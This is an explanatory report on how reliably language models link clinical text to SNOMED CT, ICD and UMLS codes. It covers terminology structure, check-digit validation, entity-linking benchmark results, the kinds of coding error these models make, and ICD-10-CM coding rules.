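# How reliable is clinical decision support from language models grounded in SNOMED CT, ICD and other medical terminologies?

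## Medical terminologies and the ways a language model is connected to them

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient at the time of a decision. A familiar example is an alert when a doctor prescribes a drug that is dangerous for someone with the patient's other illnesses. The software has to recognize the drug and the illness however the clinician words them, so hospitals record both as codes from a medical terminology. This is a controlled vocabulary in which each clinical idea has its own identifier.

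Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, process and generate ordinary prose without needing codes. They also produce false statements that read as smoothly as true ones. Hospitals and software makers hope to reduce these errors by grounding the models, which means giving them outside content to base answers on, such as codes, relations between concepts, or documents. Much of this work uses SNOMED CT, the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) and the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS).

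### What SNOMED CT, ICD and UMLS contain

SNOMED CT is a vocabulary of several hundred thousand concepts for writing detailed clinical records. The *SNOMED CT Starter Guide*, from SNOMED International, the non-profit organization that owns the terminology, explains that each concept stands for one clinical meaning and has a unique number. Descriptions give the concept readable names. It has one "fully specified name" per language, worded to distinguish it from every other concept, and any number of synonyms. Two concepts may share a synonym, so the number identifies which one a record refers to.

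Relationships are the remaining building block, and they connect concepts. The most common type, "is a", links a specific concept to a more general one, called its parent (viral pneumonia is a pneumonia), and a concept may have several parents. More than a hundred other types describe a concept's defining characteristics. For example, viral pneumonia has a virus as its causative agent and lung tissue as its finding site.

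The table shows the SNOMED CT concept for a heart attack and its nearest ICD-10 counterpart. The SNOMED CT details come from *Myocardial infarction*, a page on the commercial code-lookup site Find-A-Code. The ICD-10 details come from *Chapter IX Diseases of the circulatory system* in the online edition published by the NHS, the British health service.

| | SNOMED CT | ICD-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 22298006 | I21.9 |
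| Formal name | Myocardial infarction (disorder) | Acute myocardial infarction, unspecified |
| Other wordings | Heart attack; cardiac infarction; infarction of heart; MI - myocardial infarction | Myocardial infarction (acute) NOS (not otherwise specified) |
| What stands above it | Parents include ischemic heart disease (414545008) and myocardial necrosis (251061000) | Category I21, acute myocardial infarction, within the block of ischemic heart diseases |
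| Finding site | Myocardium structure (74281007), the heart muscle | No separate entry |
| Old infarction | A narrower concept beneath this one (1755008) | A different category, I25.2 |

The last row reflects a difference of purpose. The World Health Organization (WHO) maintains ICD so that people can compare causes of illness and death between countries and over time. WHO's *International Statistical Classification of Diseases and Related Health Problems (ICD)* also lists payment and service planning among its uses. Counting cases requires clear category boundaries, so ICD-10 has notes on what each category includes and excludes. Category I21 covers myocardial infarctions up to four weeks from onset, I22 covers a further infarction within those four weeks, and I25.2 covers a healed one. The US public health agency CDC explains that some chapters group diseases by cause and others by body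 system, and that cause generally takes priority when a disease fits both.

ICD-11 came into effect in 2022, but by May 2024 only 14 countries and areas had begun to collect or report data with it. ICD-10 and its US version, ICD-10-CM, therefore remain in wide use.

SNOMED CT is far more detailed than ICD. *ValueSet MyocardialInfarction*, published by the health data standards body HL7, lists 126 SNOMED CT concepts at or below 22298006 (myocardial infarction), whereas the ICD code I21 has six subdivisions. Official maps from SNOMED CT to ICD lose some of this detail. According to the *Myocardial necrosis* entry in ART-DECOR, an online terminology browser, myocardial necrosis always maps to I21.9, even though it is broader than infarction and also covers heart-muscle damage from drugs. I21.9 alone is therefore not enough for a program to identify the SNOMED CT concept the clinician meant.

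Some SNOMED CT concepts have no ICD-10-CM target. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT to ICD-10-CM Release Notes* (2024) list 134,654 source concepts in the US map and 10,277 that the mappers could not assign, because their meaning was ambiguous or outside the scope of ICD-10-CM. SNOMED International's *Mapping SNOMED CT to ICD-10-CM Technical Specifications* (2025) accordingly describe a use in which the map supplies candidate codes and a professional coder reviews them before the bill goes to the insurer.

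UMLS links medical vocabularies to one another. The US National Library of Medicine first released it in 1990. Its main part, the Metathesaurus, groups names from different vocabularies that have the same meaning and gives each group an identifier. The identifier for myocardial infarction is C0027051. The entry *myocardial infarction* in Disease Ontology, a research catalog of diseases, lists this identifier with the ICD-10-CM code I21 and D009203, the code in the subject headings that librarians use to index medical articles. According to the National Library of Medicine (2026), UMLS now contains about 3.53 million concepts and 18.06 million names from 195 source vocabularies.

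*Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models* (Zeng, Frisoni and colleagues, 2026) points out that each source vocabulary in UMLS keeps its own semantics, so UMLS is not a single merged system. UMLS preserves more than a thousand relation names from the source vocabularies and sorts the relations into 13 broad types. It adds about 130 semantic types, such as *Disease or Syndrome*, that indicate what sort of thing a concept is.

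None of the three terminologies explains how to treat patients. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Clinical Decision Support Guide* shows where conventional, rule-based software gets its medical advice. First Databank, a company that sells drug information, maintains its own list of conditions that matter for prescribing and links SNOMED CT codes to them. Some links are obvious, such as the one for the asthma code, but others require clinical knowledge, such as the link from the code for draining amniotic fluid under ultrasound guidance to "pregnancy". When a doctor prescribes propranolol, a beta blocker, and the patient's record contains a code linked to asthma, the software raises an alert. SNOMED CT identifies the condition and places it in a hierarchy, while First Databank supplies the knowledge that propranolol can provoke an asthma attack.

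### An invented emergency note

Real notes are harder to code than the table suggests. The following one is invented:

> 72-year-old on warfarin. Chest pain. r/o MI. MCV 104.

The drug warfarin slows blood clotting, which raises the risk of bleeding. "R/o MI" is short for "rule out myocardial infarction", which means the doctor suspects a heart attack and wants tests to exclude it. Mean corpuscular volume (MCV) is the average size of the red blood cells, and 104 femtoliters is slightly above the usual adult range.

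Looking up "MI" in SNOMED CT easily leads to the code 22298006. Entered on its own as a diagnosis, that code records that the patient has had a heart attack, which is not in the note. For such cases, SNOMED CT has a branch called "situation with explicit context", whose concepts include the circumstances in their meaning, such as *past history of myocardial infarction* or *family history of glaucoma*. Users can also combine codes to record, for example, a heart attack in the patient's father. Alternatively, the record system may have a separate field that marks the diagnosis as suspected. The plain code is then acceptable, provided that every program reading the record also reads that field. SNOMED International warns that overlaps between a record's structure and the terminology can lead to ambiguous and conflicting interpretations.

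### Why a language model can state a false code fluently

A language model writes in tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each step it computes how probable every possible next token is, given the text so far, and selects one of the likelier ones. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers used in this computation, until text resembling the training material becomes probable. Much of the output is true because much of that material is true, but no step compares a finished sentence with a reference work. In their 2024 review, *Use of SNOMED CT in Large Language Models*, Chang and Sung note that the facts a model has learned are stored implicitly in its parameters, where they are hard to verify or change.

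Codes are particularly hard for language models. The term "myocardial infarction" appears in many texts about hearts, blocked arteries and dying tissue, which give a model clues to its meaning, but the digits of its SNOMED CT code, 22298006, contain no such clues. A model cannot work out the code from an understanding of heart disease and can only reproduce it if training made those digits probable enough. If training did not, the model will still most likely respond to a request for the code with a string of digits.

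In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) contrast language models with older coding software, which selects from a fixed list and so cannot return a code from outside it. They gave hospital discharge summaries to three leading models and found nonexistent codes in the output of all three. Most of the malformed codes had the wrong last digit, which is a checksum calculated from the digits before it. For instance, 22298007 looks valid but can never be a SNOMED CT identifier, because the digits 2229800 require a 6 at the end.

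Prose has no built-in error check like a checksum. The sentence "Warfarin interacts with this antibiotic" reads the same whichever antibiotic it is about, so a reader who doesn't already know which antibiotics interact with warfarin can't tell from the wording whether it is true.

### Ways of grounding a model

**Looking codes up.** The model writes a search request instead of writing a code from memory. For the invented note, it might send "myocardial infarction" to a terminology server, a program that holds a release of SNOMED CT and answers queries about its concepts and relationships. The server returns matching concepts with their codes, and the model chooses one or searches again. *Large Language Models in Bio-Ontology Research* (Manda, 2025), a review, describes this kind of retrieval as a way to tie a model's probabilistic output to established identifiers.

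If ordinary software, rather than the model, copies the code from the server's reply, a fabricated code cannot get through. Born and colleagues had the models themselves select from five retrieved candidates, and two of the three models still produced one nonexistent code each. The lookup is also limited to the release on the server. *Persistent asthma* (5281000124103), for example, belongs to the US edition of SNOMED CT, so a search of the International Edition will not find it.

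One way to connect a terminology to a language model is to place its content in the prompt, the text the model receives before it writes. Zeng and colleagues break this method into three steps. Software first finds the medical expressions in the question and assigns each its concept, which is called entity linking. It then follows relations from those concepts to collect neighboring ones. Finally, it writes the result as lines of text, such as "myocardial infarction, finding site, myocardium structure", and adds them to the question. If entity linking misses an expression, no later step can recover the knowledge attached to it.

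The collected facts form a knowledge graph, in which named relations join pairs of concepts. Some systems process the graph in a separate neural network and feed its output into the language model. In the research on medical question answering, Zeng and colleagues counted nine systems that do this and five that put the relations into words instead.

**Retrieving documents.** In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search fetches passages from guidelines, journal articles or the patient's own notes, and the model writes its answer with those passages in its prompt. Documents can contain information that a terminology lacks. For example, a guideline might cover clot-dissolving treatment for a heart attack patient who already takes warfarin, while the relations of 22298006 only define a heart attack as an infarct of the heart muscle. Terminologies can also help with the search, since their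 synonyms let a query for "heart attack" find a document that only uses the term "myocardial infarction".

The term RAG also covers searches that fetch terminology entries rather than documents, and Born and colleagues use it for their lookup experiment. A buyer therefore cannot tell from the label alone what a product retrieves.

**Training on the terminology.** Developers can add a terminology's names and relations to the training material, so that the model's parameters encode them. This was the usual approach in early research. Of the 37 studies from 2018 to 2023 that Chang and Sung reviewed, 28 fed SNOMED CT into the model's input, mostly by using concept names to enlarge the training text. Five used additional modules to merge SNOMED CT with the model, and five consulted it as an outside source at run time. Most of the studies used BERT and its relatives, earlier models that researchers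 use mainly to classify and compare text, so the findings apply only partly to systems that write whole answers. Only 19 of the 37 compared performance with and without SNOMED CT.

Training a language model on a medical terminology has two drawbacks. What the model learned does not update when the terminology changes, and SNOMED International publishes a new International Edition every month. The model also generates codes token by token, so even training on every SNOMED CT name and number can make the correct code more probable but cannot rule out a false one.

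These methods are easy to combine. A hospital system might look up codes for a clinical note, use the codes' names to search a collection of guidelines, and pass all of this to a model trained on medical text. If the system performs better than an ungrounded model, only an ablation, an experiment that removes one part at a time, can show which part was responsible.

### Kinds of error

"Hallucination", the common word for a model's false output, covers mistakes with different causes and remedies. Two kinds concern codes.

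A *fabricated code* is one that does not exist in the terminology release the user specified, even if it exists elsewhere. In tests by Born and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sometimes labeled "MCV" with codes from LOINC, a vocabulary for laboratory tests and other observations, although it was instructed to use SNOMED CT. One of these codes, 787-2, correctly refers to mean corpuscular volume, but another, 33728-7, refers to the maximum dimension of a tumor.

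A *wrong valid code* exists in the terminology but does not mean what the text says. In the invented note, 22298006 is a wrong valid code for "r/o MI" if nothing else in the record marks the heart attack as unconfirmed. A program can catch a fabricated code by checking it against the release files, but a wrong valid code passes that check and can be found only by comparing it with the note.

Three further kinds concern the answer that the clinician reads. An *unsupported statement*, such as "the patient has had a previous heart attack", has no support in the patient's record or the supplied sources, though it may be true. An *omission* leaves out something clinically necessary. For example, an assessment of this patient's chest pain that never mentions warfarin is dangerous even if every sentence in it is true. A *harmful recommendation* would injure the patient if followed, such as advice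 to start a second anticlotting drug at full dose without first measuring how strongly the warfarin is acting.

A recommendation can be harmful even when a reliable source supports it. Suppose a retrieved guideline recommends the second drug for heart attacks in general but covers patients on warfarin in a later chapter that the search did not fetch. The model's advice for a patient on warfarin would then match its source, and a check for unsupported statements would find nothing wrong.

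Correcting one error can also cause another. A filter that deletes every code missing from the release will remove the fabricated LOINC code for MCV, but the coded record will then omit the enlarged red cells. Similarly, software that deletes every unsourced sentence may remove the warning about bleeding.

### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers usually score coding with three measures. Precision is the share of the codes a system returned that are correct. Recall is the share of the codes it should have returned that it did return. F1 combines them as

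F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall),

an average that stays close to the lower of the two, so that a system cannot earn a high score by returning only a few safe codes or by returning everything.

Suppose an expert finds ten codes in a note, and a system returns eight, of which six are correct, one is fabricated and one is valid but wrong. Precision is 6/8 (75 percent), recall is 6/10 (60 percent) and F1 is about 67 percent. The developers then make the model choose every code from a list of search results, but the search misses the right concept for three expressions. For those three, the model picks valid but wrong codes, which replace the fabricated code and two correct ones. The system still returns eight codes, and none are fabricated, but only four are correct. Precision falls to 50 percent, recall to 40 percent and F1 to about 44 percent.

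Born and colleagues observed this pattern on a larger scale. With retrieval, GPT-5.2's fabricated codes fell from 13.6 percent of its output to none, but its precision also fell, from 72 to 16 percent. The size of that drop is specific to their setup. They fixed the search at five candidates and did not try to optimize it, and their answer key came partly from coding software that their company sells. A better search would presumably have reduced precision less. Even so, a vendor could accurately report that its product no longer invents codes even if the product assigns more wrong codes than before.

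All three measures weight every code equally. A system that misses the warfarin in the invented note gets the same score as one that misses the MCV, although the warfarin matters far more to the next decision.

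## Linking clinical text to SNOMED CT concepts

Software can look up what SNOMED CT contains about a note such as "Chest pain. r/o MI. MCV 104" only after entity linking, which ties each concept to particular words in the note. ICD coding for billing, by contrast, summarizes a whole hospital stay.

### The steps of a linker

DrivenData hosts a public competition in linking clinical text to SNOMED CT concepts. Its worked example, *SNOMED CT Entity Linking Challenge*, divides the task into recognizing expressions, generating candidate concepts and selecting one of them.

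Recognition means marking where each expression starts and stops, and the boundaries can change the meaning. In one note that Born and colleagues examined, human annotators marked only "infiltrates" and linked it to infiltration, a procedure, but the full expression was "parenchymal infiltrates", an abnormality on a lung image.

SNOMED CT is too large for a model to consider every concept each time, so a search picks out a handful of candidates. One common method uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a piece of text, and training gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. The software computes an embedding for each concept name in advance. When it meets a new expression, it computes an embedding for that too and compares it with the stored ones, usually by cosine similarity:

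similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| and |b| are the geometric lengths of the two lists when treated as vectors. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) the result is 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries. The search returns the concepts with the highest similarity.

The result depends on which names the developers put in the index. "MI" doesn't look much like "Myocardial infarction (disorder)", but SNOMED CT also has the synonym "MI - myocardial infarction", which is much easier to match if the index includes it.

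In the last step, a model or a scoring program uses the surrounding text to choose among the candidates. "MI" can also stand for mitral insufficiency, a leaking heart valve, and only the context shows which is meant. A good model or program can also reject all the candidates, since the search returns its nearest matches even when none of them fits.

Columbia University's *Beyond the Guesswork* describes a system in which a language model only rewrites ambiguous expressions more clearly. The system checks that each rewrite keeps the original meaning, and a conventional matching program then assigns the UMLS concept. The Columbia researchers report better accuracy, especially for rare and abbreviated terms.

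### The parts of a SNOMED CT identifier

When a language model writes a code from memory, the structure of the identifier determines which of its mistakes a program can detect.

SNOMED International's *SCTID Representation* explains that the digits show what kind of item they identify and where it comes from. The code 22298006 has three parts:

| Digits | Part | Function |
|---|---|---|
| 22298 | Item identifier | Distinguishes this concept from others |
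| 00 | Partition identifier | Marks a concept from the International Edition; 01 would mark a description and 02 a relationship |
| 6 | Check digit | Helps to detect copying errors |

According to SNOMED International's *Item-Identifier Digits*, item identifiers usually follow the arbitrary order in which items were added to SNOMED CT. Neighboring numbers can therefore belong to unrelated concepts.

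National and corporate extensions use a longer format. The US code for persistent asthma, 5281000124103, splits into 528, 1000124, 10 and 3. The seven-digit namespace, 1000124, identifies the organization that issued the code, and 10 marks a concept from an extension.

### Working out the check digit

The check digit comes from an algorithm that Jacobus Verhoeff published in 1969. SNOMED International's *Check digit computation* gives the procedure and its lookup tables. The algorithm processes the identifier from right to left. It replaces each digit with a value that depends on the digit and its position, then combines that value with a running result that starts at zero.

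The rule for combining them comes from the symmetries of a regular pentagon. The numbers 0 to 4 stand for its rotations and 5 to 9 for its reflections. If a is the running value, b is the substitute and "mod 5" means the remainder after division by 5, the new running value is:

| a | b | New running value |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0–4 | (a + b) mod 5 |
| 0–4 | 5–9 | 5 + ((a + b) mod 5) |
| 5–9 | 0–4 | 5 + ((a − b) mod 5) |
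| 5–9 | 5–9 | (a − b) mod 5 |

To find the check digit for 2229800, the program leaves position 0 free and starts with the rightmost digit at position 1:

| Position | Digit | Substitute | Running value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 5 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| 7 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The check digit has to cancel the final value, 6. Six stands for a reflection, and reflecting a pentagon twice in the same line restores it, so 6 cancels itself. The check digit is therefore 6, and the complete code is 22298006. To verify the code, a program runs the same procedure on all eight digits and accepts the code if the final value is zero.

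The three 2s receive different substitutes because each is in a different position. The order of combination also matters, because rotating a pentagon and then reflecting it gives a different result from reflecting it and then rotating it. These two properties let the algorithm detect swapped digits, which a simple sum would miss.

Verhoeff designed the check for human copying errors. It catches any error in a single digit and any swap of two neighboring digits. SNOMED International estimates that it misses 2 to 3 percent of errors overall, mostly added or omitted digits. It offers less protection against invented numbers, because one of the ten possible last digits is correct whatever the preceding digits are.

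A code can also pass the check-digit test and still be useless. Retired codes and codes from another country's extension pass. The code for ischemic heart disease, 414545008, passes even if the note is about a broken wrist. SNOMED International's *Example SNOMED CT identifiers* includes 100014, which has a correct check digit but identifies a description, so it cannot stand for a diagnosis.

### Three language models, with and without retrieval

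Born and colleagues measured how often language models make these mistakes. Their material was 272 discharge summaries from a Boston hospital, of which they kept 68 for testing. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in four set-ups:

- **Positions supplied.** The model received the note and the exact position of each expression, and only had to supply the codes.
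- **End to end.** The model had to find the expressions, state the character positions at which each began and ended, and supply the codes.
- **Mentions.** The model named each expression and its occurrence, such as the third "hypertension" in the note. Ordinary software then found the position.
- **Retrieval.** The model named the expressions, an embedding search fetched five candidates for each, and the model chose one or none.

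They also ran KIRI, a specialized linker built around a dictionary, which cannot return a code from outside its list.

| Set-up | Nonexistent codes, share of all output | Nonexistent codes, share of distinct codes | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions supplied | 14–19% | 34–53% | Not reported |
| End to end | 12–19% | 19–55% | 2–16% |
| Mentions | 11–18% | 25–35% | 44–61% |
| Retrieval | 0–0.003% | 0–0.02% | 19–23% |
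| KIRI | 0% | 0% | 78% |

The two columns for nonexistent codes differ because one is micro-averaged and the other is macro-averaged. Micro-averaging counts every code in the output, whereas macro-averaging here counts each distinct code once. Suppose a model returns 100 codes, where 90 are repeats of ten real codes and the other ten are all different fabrications. The micro-averaged fabrication rate is 10 out of 100, or 10 percent, while the macro-averaged rate is 10 out of 20, or 50 percent.

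The models repeated a few fabricated codes often and produced many others only once or a few times. A hospital therefore can't rely on a list of known false codes and has to check every code against the SNOMED CT release.

The very low end-to-end scores mostly reflect a different weakness, which is that language models are poor at counting characters because they process text as tokens. A model could therefore attach a correct code to the wrong words. The mentions set-up removed that obstacle, and F1 rose to between 44 and 61 percent. Even there, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, missed nearly half of the expressions.

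All three models had a higher fabrication rate when the positions were supplied than in the mentions set-up. This is probably because a model that chooses its own expressions can skip difficult ones, whereas here it had to give a code for every expression and the prompt offered no way to decline.

In this set-up, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the expected code for 45 percent of the expressions, a real code that did not match the answer key for 41 percent, and a nonexistent code for about 14 percent. The share of real but mismatched codes was 56 percent for GPT-5.2 and 42 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nonexistent codes were therefore a smaller problem than mismatched ones, although some of the mismatches were close in meaning to the expected concept.

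### Which codes and expressions went wrong

Born and colleagues' tables imply that 96 to 99 percent of the distinct nonexistent codes were malformed in every set-up without retrieval, although their conclusion puts the share at about one-third. Most had a wrong check digit, and in GPT-5.2's mentions set-up, 27 percent also had an invalid partition identifier. A few lines of code running Verhoeff's algorithm would have caught almost every fabrication in this experiment, though they could not have supplied the right codes.

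The check does not catch codes that are real but retired. Without retrieval, these made up between 3.6 and 4.7 percent of the distinct codes, and retrieval reduced this share to about 0.6 percent. The models may have seen a code many times in training without any sign of which release it came from.

All three models also mixed codes from several extensions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 drew on ten in the end-to-end set-up. Claude Opus 4.6 drew on only two when it received the positions, but one belonged to the British health service and the other to Kaiser Permanente, an American healthcare company. A British code may be right for the expression and still not work in an American hospital's software. The models also invented about a dozen namespaces that no organization holds.

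Short laboratory abbreviations most often led to fabricated codes. MCV, from the invented emergency note, was among the five worst expressions in six of the nine combinations of model and set-up without retrieval. MCH (the average amount of hemoglobin in a red cell) and RDW (the variation in red cell size) also often led to fabricated codes. GPT-5.2's LOINC codes also appeared for these abbreviations.

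In each set-up, at least half of the 100 expressions with the most fabrications had a valid SNOMED CT concept in the answer key, so missing concepts don't fully explain the fabrications. Rarity also explains little. Codes for rarer concepts were only very slightly more likely to be fabricated, and the frequency of the expression made no significant difference.

### How far the scores can be trusted

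The counts of nonexistent codes are easy to confirm against the release files, but the F1 scores depend on an answer key with several weaknesses.

Born and colleagues added and replaced annotations in the data using a linker sold by their company, Emtelligent. They then used a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to remove the links it classified as wrong. It removed 13 percent of the links, including some valid ones, such as "vomiting" in "no vomiting". Emtelligent's linker scored 90 percent against the resulting annotations, which it had helped produce. The researchers acknowledge this bias and do not present the score as a fair comparison.

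KIRI also had the advantage of training on the other 204 notes, from which it could learn what the annotators tended to mark and which of several similar concepts they preferred. The language models were given none of these notes. They were also prompted for medications, although the answer key excluded medicinal products. If the scoring did not filter these out, a correct code for warfarin would have counted as an error.

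The unoptimized search also limited the models' performance. It indexed only fully specified names, not the synonyms that could have linked "MI" or "MCV" to the right concept, and it searched for each expression without its surrounding text.

Many of the retrieval errors were concepts close in meaning to the correct one. On a score that gives partial credit for such concepts, retrieval reached 41 to 45 percent, against 17 to 27 percent in the mentions set-up. Retrieval's score may be slightly inflated, because both the scoring and the search for candidates used OpenAI embeddings. Still, the fall in F1 overstates how much further the models' answers were from the intended meanings with retrieval. Whether a close but incorrect code matters depends on its use. For example, a code one level too general may still work for an alert that applies to all heart disease, but will not work for one that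 applies only to infarction.

### The SNOMED CT Entity Linking Challenge

The discharge summaries came from a competition that SNOMED International sponsored between December 2023 and March 2024. Six annotators with clinical backgrounds marked 74,808 expressions and linked them to 6,624 concepts, using only the branches for clinical findings, procedures and body structures (Davidson, Hardman and colleagues, 2025, *SNOMED CT entity linking challenge*).

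The competition scored entries by intersection over union (IoU). For each concept, this is the number of characters that both the system and the annotators linked to it, divided by the number that either linked to it. If the annotators linked "CT head" to a head scan and the system linked only "CT" to it, the score for that concept is 2 ÷ 7, or 0.29. The final score is the average over concepts, so a rare concept counts as much as a common one and each concept the system wrongly adds scores zero.

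This helps explain why retrieval lowered F1 but raised IoU in Born and colleagues' results. IoU rose from 5–9 percent in the mentions set-up to 12–15 percent. Each distinct fabricated code had added a zero to the IoU average, and retrieval removed these zeros. Retrieval may also have improved results on rare concepts but worsened them on common ones that the models had memorised.

KIRI won the competition with a score of 0.420, and SNOBERT, which used BERT models, came second with 0.419. The third-place team, which scored 0.378, trained generative language models and gave them retrieved candidates to choose from. The median entry scored 0.257. Davidson and colleagues concluded that none of the entries was usable for clinical decision support.

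The main obstacle was a shortage of examples. The three winners scored between 0.47 and 0.53 on concepts that appeared in the training notes, but only between 0.23 and 0.27 on concepts that did not. Ambiguous wording caused further errors. The annotators linked "stable" and a few similar expressions to "patient's condition stable" 206 times and to "symptom not changed" 20 times, and all three winners missed every case of "symptom not changed". Some of the annotators' choices between similar concepts were arbitrary, so no system could have predicted them from the text.

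The annotators also disagreed with one another about which concepts a note contained. Their average agreement was 0.85, which the organizers treat as the highest score a system could reach. Hardman, Banks and colleagues (2026) report in *SNOMED CT Entity Linking Challenge* that a later quality review changed about 4.5 percent of the annotations.

To keep the task manageable, the organizers did not ask annotators to record whether a finding was present, absent or in the past. "No pneumonia" received the same code as "pneumonia", and a relative's illness received the same code as the patient's. Under this rule, the expected answer for "r/o MI" (rule out myocardial infarction) would be 22298006, the plain code for myocardial infarction. Even a perfect score would therefore not show that a linker can tell whether a patient has a condition. A hospital that used such a linker would need another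 program to detect doubt, negation and family history.

### Where current linkers lose accuracy

In March 2026 the organizers reopened the task as a permanent benchmark, with 20 new hidden notes. *SNO-PI* (Songsiritat, 2026) describes the system that led the benchmark in October, with an IoU of 0.539. The organizers' dictionary system, based on KIRI's approach, scored 0.458. Another of their systems, which combines an embedding search with the language model Qwen3, scored 0.232. Combining retrieval with a language model therefore doesn't guarantee good linking, even on the original kind of answer key.

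SNO-PI uses a dictionary and a trained recognizer to look for expressions. Its index contains every name and synonym in the three branches, along with 12,700 wordings from the annotated notes. Seven models then score ten candidates for each expression, plus the option "none". Most of these models were first trained to match synonyms to concepts in SNOMED CT itself, so they had some training on concepts absent from the notes.

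Songsiritat measured the losses at each step on local test notes, using a slightly earlier version of the system. It identified the exact boundaries of 94 percent of the expressions. The ten candidates included the right concept 97 percent of the time when that concept appeared in the training notes, and 77 percent of the time when it did not. Replacing the selector with a perfect one would have raised IoU from 0.53 to 0.82. Perfect retrieval would then have added 0.06, and perfect recognition the remaining 0.12.

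When the search is good, selection becomes the hardest step, partly because the system must predict which terms the annotators marked. They linked every mention of "pcp" in 32 notes and none in 38 others. Exact scoring also makes the losses look larger. If the annotators chose "staghorn calculus", a large branching kidney stone, the answer "renal calculus" scores no better than an unrelated disease.

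*A framework for structuring Thai medical documents* (Tangchitnob, Ponthongmak and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between recognition and linking. The study used a handmade answer key, and the researchers were not selling a linker. They tested four language models on 200 hospital documents, using a search for candidate concepts and a second program to reorder them. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an F1 of 83 percent for finding expressions when approximate boundaries were accepted. When both the expression and the concept had to match exactly, the four models scored 27 to 45 percent. Accepting closely related concepts raised the best score to 55 percent.

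Some of the Thai errors would matter in practice. The models often dropped "child C" from "alcoholic cirrhosis child C", losing the grade that marks the liver disease as severe. They sometimes took a common Thai phrase, literally "able to lie flat", for a body position, although to a doctor it means that the patient does not become breathless when lying down. Other mistakes came from gaps in SNOMED CT. It had no specific concept for the medicinal mushroom lingzhi, so the linker chose "mushroom".

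### Better results on short phrases

Selecting a code is much easier when a person has already isolated the expression and the list of codes is short. In *Large language models as medical code selectors*, Anjos de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues (2026) tested 33 models on 437 Brazilian Portuguese phrases that people had typed into a medical search engine. The models chose ICPC-2 codes from candidates found by searching 73,563 terms, including colloquial words and acronyms. ICPC-2 is a primary care classification with about 1,300 categories. Twenty-eight models achieved an F1 above 0.8, and the best reached 0.874.

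Most of the performance came from the search. Always taking its first result, without a language model, scored 0.804, and the best model added only 0.07. GPT-4o scored 0.427 without the search, and between 0.27 and 0.31 higher with the search results. Almost all the codes that the models returned were real.

These scores are weak evidence of how well the models would code whole clinical notes, because the models did not have to find the expressions themselves and the answer key accepted several codes for an ambiguous phrase. For example, ICPC-2 has separate codes for chest pain from the heart, the muscles and the airways, and another for chest pain from an unspecified source. In a real record, a clinician has to choose one code using information that is not in the phrase itself.

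The models also rarely declined to answer, although the prompt allowed it, and sometimes chose a code even for an unintelligible phrase. In 49 percent of the wrong answers, the model passed over a suitable code in the search results, and in 35 percent the phrase was too vague for any code. Better retrieval would have prevented only the other 16 percent, in which the search missed the right code.

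*An Agentic Model Context Protocol Framework for Medical Concept Standardization* (Ahn, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the model writes its own search requests to look up concept numbers in OMOP, a standard format for research databases that has its own identifiers. In a test on 48 drug terms without the lookup tool, about 10 percent of the numbers the model gave did not exist, and the rest belonged to different concepts from the ones it named. With the tool, all the numbers existed.

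The next test used 150 terms for drugs, procedures and measurements. For 142 of them, human specialists had already entered a mapping in the hospital's database. Two experts judged 8.5 percent of the system's mappings for these terms completely wrong, compared with 24.6 percent of the specialists' mappings. A model with a lookup tool can therefore do better than existing human work on isolated terms, though it still assigns some real codes to the wrong terms.

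Such a tool can also save time when a person checks its suggestions. Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Evaluation of SNOMED CT Automated Mapping Tool*, report that their tool cut the time needed to map and validate each item by 75 to 90 percent, but it had trouble with ambiguous terms, abbreviations and differences in level of detail.

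## Assigning ICD codes under official coding rules

When a patient leaves an American hospital, a professional coder reads the record and chooses one set of ICD-10-CM codes for the whole stay. The codes go to the insurer with the bill and later into health statistics. Unlike an entity linker, the coder does not tie each code to particular words. Coders report only the conditions that affected care during the stay, not every disease the record mentions. Software that links every phrase correctly can therefore still produce the wrong set of codes.

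### The index, the list and the rules

Two US government agencies, the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) and CMS, help write the coding rules that hospitals must follow under federal law. CMS oversees the public insurance programs Medicare and Medicaid. CMS and NCHS's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026) describes the two parts of the classification. The Alphabetic Index matches terms to codes and includes a separate index for causes of injury and tables for tumors and drugs. The Tabular List gives the codes by chapter, with notes on their use.

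A coder looks up a term in the index and then reads the code's entry in the Tabular List, where a note may require a second code or rule out a combination. For example, when Parkinson's disease causes dementia, the Parkinson's code must come before the dementia code.

Some rules require coders to record information that no doctor wrote down. If the index joins two conditions with the word "with", coders presume that one caused the other unless the record clearly states that they are unrelated. A patient with high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease therefore gets two codes, one for hypertensive kidney disease (instead of the ordinary code for high blood pressure) and one for the stage of the kidney disease.

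The rules for uncertain diagnoses depend on the setting. If an inpatient's diagnosis is still "suspected" or "probable" at discharge, the coder codes it as if it were confirmed. In outpatient care, which includes emergency visits that don't lead to admission, coders leave out uncertain diagnoses and code the symptoms instead. A coder would therefore code the invented emergency note with "r/o MI" as chest pain. If the hospital admitted the same patient and the discharge summary still listed a probable heart attack, the coder would code a heart attack.

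### Coding a broken wrist

Suppose a woman slips on the wet kitchen floor of her house and breaks her right wrist. Her record needs at least three codes:

| What the code records | Where the coder looks | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Closed fracture of the lower end of the right radius, first course of treatment | Main index, then Tabular List | S52.501A |
| Fall on the same level from slipping | Index of external causes, then Tabular List | W01.0XXA |
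| Kitchen of a single-family house | Index of external causes, then Tabular List | Y92.010 |

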